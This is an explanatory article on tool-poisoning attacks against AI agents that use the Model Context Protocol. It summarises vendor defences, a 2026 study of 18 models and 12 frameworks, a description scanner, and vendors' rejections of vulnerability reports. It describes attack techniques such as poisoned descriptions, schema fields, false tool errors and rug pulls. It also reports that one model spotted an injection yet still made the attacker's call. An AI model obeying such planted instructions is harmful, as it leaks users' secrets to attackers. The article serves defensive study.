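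Some companies have built these protections themselves. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* specifies fingerprinting each tool's description and schema and comparing the fingerprint with a stored copy. It also covers tool outputs, with a choice of blocking, cleaning or logging suspicious responses. The specification does not show how many attacks this design would stop. Trail of Bits' mcp-context-protector pins tool definitions when the user first accepts them.

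### What annotations can do, and what counts as a vulnerability

The project has also considered whether tool annotations could help clients judge risk. *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Hungerford, Morrow and Chang, 2026) describes four existing hints, which indicate whether a tool only reads data, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool deals with the outside world. A client might skip the confirmation window for a read-only tool, or block tools that connect to the outside world once the agent has read private data.

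Because the server supplies the annotations, Justin Spahr-Summers, a co-creator of MCP, asked during the original review how a client could use a flag that it can't trust. Hungerford and colleagues acknowledge on the Model Context Protocol blog that a server can claim to be read-only and delete files anyway, and that annotations don't help a model resist planted instructions. They recommend network controls or sandboxes where users need a guarantee.

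Five proposals for new or related annotations were open in March 2026, including trust and sensitivity labels proposed jointly by GitHub and OpenAI. The Model Context Protocol group on annotations is also asking whether tool responses should carry them. A label on a response could help in the weather scenario, where a legitimate tool could tell the client that its text came from an outside service. It would help much less with Kosman's calculator, because the tool's owner could label a false error as safe.

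The project's security policy excludes some risks that arise when a client starts a server on the user's own computer. According to the Model Context Protocol summary, the official toolkits do not protect the two programs from each other in that case. The maintainers reason that a malicious server can already run any code it likes, though this reasoning does not extend to remote servers. They do not treat a report as a vulnerability if it shows only that one of these local programs can crash or stall the other, but they do accept reports of sandbox escapes and stolen login tokens.

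### A test of 12 frameworks and 18 models

By 2026, tool poisoning had entered official guidance. Farooq Shaikh and Biagio Montaruli, researchers at the software company Dynatrace, note that OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of common software risks, had included it in its MCP list as MCP03. They also cite MCP security guidance that the US National Security Agency issued in 2026. They credit OWASP with the idea of poisoning schema fields and do not cite CyberArk.

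In November 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli published *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, which examined how often poisoned tools cause harm when the tools run, and whether agent frameworks such as LangChain add any protection. The earlier MCPTox benchmark had tested 20 agents with 45 real MCP servers and found success rates of up to 72.8%, but it counted an attack as successful if the model produced the call the attacker intended, without running that call.

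Each test gave an agent a harmless request and connected it to two servers. One offered ordinary tools for handling files and sending web requests, and the other offered poisoned tools. A folder contained a planted secret, and a separate program on the same computer stood in for the attacker's website and logged every request it received.

From 22 to 24 July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli ran 45 attack scenarios on 18 models in 12 set-ups (11 frameworks, plus OpenAI's programming interface without a framework). Of the 9,720 combinations, 9,215 produced a verdict and the rest failed or could not run. The attacks succeeded in 2,113 of the 9,215 cases with a verdict (22.9%), but the evidence of success varied.

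| Evidence | Cases |
|---|---|
| The secret reached the attacker's website | 255 |
| A request reached the website without the secret | 487 |
| The agent made a tool call the attacker wanted, but nothing reached the website | 1,371 |

The verified thefts make up less than 3% of the scored cases, so the 22.9% figure does not measure how often agents leaked the secret. In 290 of the 1,371 weaker cases, the agent only read the planted file. In another 1,067, it called one of the malicious server's own tools, which logged the call and forwarded nothing. A real attacker running that server would already have whatever the call contained, as in Kosman's calculator attack. Shaikh and Montaruli do not report how many of these calls contained the secret, so there may have been more than 255 potential thefts.

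### How much depended on the model

The choice of model made the largest difference. Attacks succeeded in 0.4% of scored cases with Claude Fable 5, 1.5% with Claude Opus 4.8, 12.4% with GPT-5.5 and 49.7% with Amazon Nova Pro. Anthropic's newer models did much better than its older Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had a rate of 14.5%. Mistral's newer model did worse, with a rate of 43.7% for Mistral Large 3, twice that of Mistral Large 2.

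These results support Kosman's recommendation to make models more suspicious. Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused 223 times, citing the poisoned description. But Claude Sonnet 5 failed ten times, and in four of those cases it identified the instruction as a prompt injection and still made the call the attacker wanted.

Shaikh and Montaruli left out of Fable's score dozens of runs in which the provider's content filter refused the request before the model produced anything. Counting these runs as resisted attacks would keep the rate at 0.4%, while counting them all as successful attacks would raise it to 13.5%. The second assumption seems too harsh, since the filter stopped the agent from doing anything.

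All the models faced the same scenarios, which used or extended published techniques. Shaikh and Montaruli warn that some models may have seen similar attacks in training. They also didn't measure how well the agents performed without an attack, so a model's rate could be low partly because it seldom uses tools successfully. An attacker who wrote new wording for a particular model might succeed more often.

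### What the frameworks contributed

Shaikh and Montaruli read the frameworks' code and found no intentional defence against poisoned tools. Attacks succeeded between 23.4% and 26.1% of the time in nine of the 12 set-ups, including OpenAI's interface without a framework. The other three differed because of design choices made for reasons other than defence. AG2 had a rate of 4.6% because it rarely completed the outgoing calls that the attacks needed. Smolagents had the highest rate, 34.4%, which Shaikh and Montaruli attribute to its presenting tools to the model as Python code.

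Pydantic AI's rate was 16.6%, largely because it does not load two tools with the same name. In 14 of the scenarios, the malicious server copied the name of a legitimate tool, so the attack failed before reaching the model.

A similar accident might have protected other frameworks. The software that connects five frameworks, including LangChain, to MCP would have failed or dropped one of the tools when two had the same name. Shaikh and Montaruli avoided this by merging the tool lists themselves and keeping the malicious version. This let them test the models' responses, but it may have made these frameworks look more vulnerable than they are with their usual settings.

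One scenario, which hid a line break and an HTML comment in a tool's name, came close to testing Kosman's advice on strict checks. Amazon's Bedrock service, which supplied the models, rejected the name in seven frameworks, and AG2's own check rejected it too. A simple rule about permitted characters stopped this attack without anyone judging what the text meant.

### Schema fields, outputs and "parameter binding"

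The results are less useful for testing Kosman's two main claims. Shaikh and Montaruli list both schema-field poisoning and instructions in tool results as attack types, but their table of success rates has no separate row for either. Of the 45 scenarios, 26 targeted the description.

The highest rate in the table is 51.9%, for an attack called "parameter binding" that succeeded in 108 of 208 scored cases. The name suggests Kosman's parameter-name test, but the article does not describe the attack's wording and classes it under argument injection, a general software weakness in which an attacker tampers with the inputs to a command. Running one scenario across every set-up and model gives 216 cases, so the figure appears to come from a single scenario, and it is not a success rate for Kosman's method.

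Shaikh and Montaruli suggest that current models may not treat text found only in the schema as an instruction. That would count against full-schema poisoning, but their evidence is indirect. Their examples of weak attacks include hidden Unicode characters, which never succeeded, and a false claim about newly registered tools, which succeeded 3.8% of the time. A direct comparison would put the same instruction in the description, a parameter's name and an invented field in turn, and report each result.

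### A scanner that missed more than half

Shaikh and Montaruli also built a scanner that checked tool descriptions for instruction-like wording, encoded text and unusual length. It caught 20 of the 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged nine of 125 harmless descriptions from ten public servers. Six of those nine contained legitimate instructions for the model to use a related tool instead.

Every detection came from the check for instruction-like wording. The check for encoded text missed the scenarios that used a simple letter-substitution code, because it looked for other kinds of encoding. The scanner also missed attacks phrased as company policy or written in another language, and attacks through schema fields and tool results.

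Kosman had recommended scanning much more than descriptions, so this was not a full test of that advice. A scanner that read every field would have more chances to detect an attack, but it would still have trouble detecting Kosman's parameter name and would miss the weather service's false error. Shaikh and Montaruli conclude that developers should combine scanning with checks for changed definitions and checks on tool results.

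They also propose adding labels to the protocol to separate descriptions meant for people from instructions meant for the model. But a malicious server would write its own labels, which raises the same problem that Spahr-Summers saw in annotations.

### Five rejected reports

Before publishing, Shaikh and Montaruli sent five vulnerability reports to four organisations, which rejected all five. The replies show why few software makers have addressed the problem.

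The maintainers of MCP's official toolkit rejected a report about rug pulls. They said the defence is "host-side review of tool calls, not a notification the attacker controls." That is, the application should check what the agent is about to do, because a malicious server can't be relied on to announce that it has changed.

LangChain rejected two reports. It responded to the first by saying that its library should pass on MCP information as received and that validation should happen elsewhere. The second was about code that didn't check tool inputs against their schemas, and LangChain said this was intended. Cursor's input check had stopped one of Kosman's four attacks, so a client built on LangChain may need to add its own.

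Microsoft rejected a report about AutoGen, a framework related to AG2, saying its documentation tells developers to treat MCP servers as trusted. Deepset, which makes the Haystack framework, replied that users should vet outside servers like any other outside service. It agreed to explain the risk more clearly in its documentation.

Shaikh and Montaruli argue that each group leaves the defence to another and none accepts responsibility. They add that the MCP specification calls security "implementation-defined" and sets no mandatory rules for handling descriptions. They cite the November 2024 version as current, although the November 2025 version was in force when they ran the tests. The tools pages since June 2025 contain some mandatory security rules, including the one on annotations, and do not use the phrase "implementation-defined".

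Their narrower point about descriptions is largely right. The Model Context Protocol (2025) overview of the November 2025 version advises treating descriptions of a tool's behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. It also says applications must get the user's consent before any tool call, although the tools page for the same version only recommends giving the user a chance to refuse. Neither page requires clients to check descriptions for hidden instructions.

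The companies reasonably argue that a general-purpose library can't determine which instructions in a description are malicious, as the scanner's false alarms show. But telling users to choose trustworthy servers doesn't help in cases like Kosman's weather tool. The client is better placed to prevent those attacks, because it has access to the whole sequence of calls and can block a private key from being sent out. Shaikh and Montaruli did not measure how many of their attacks an approval window or a restricted network would have stopped.
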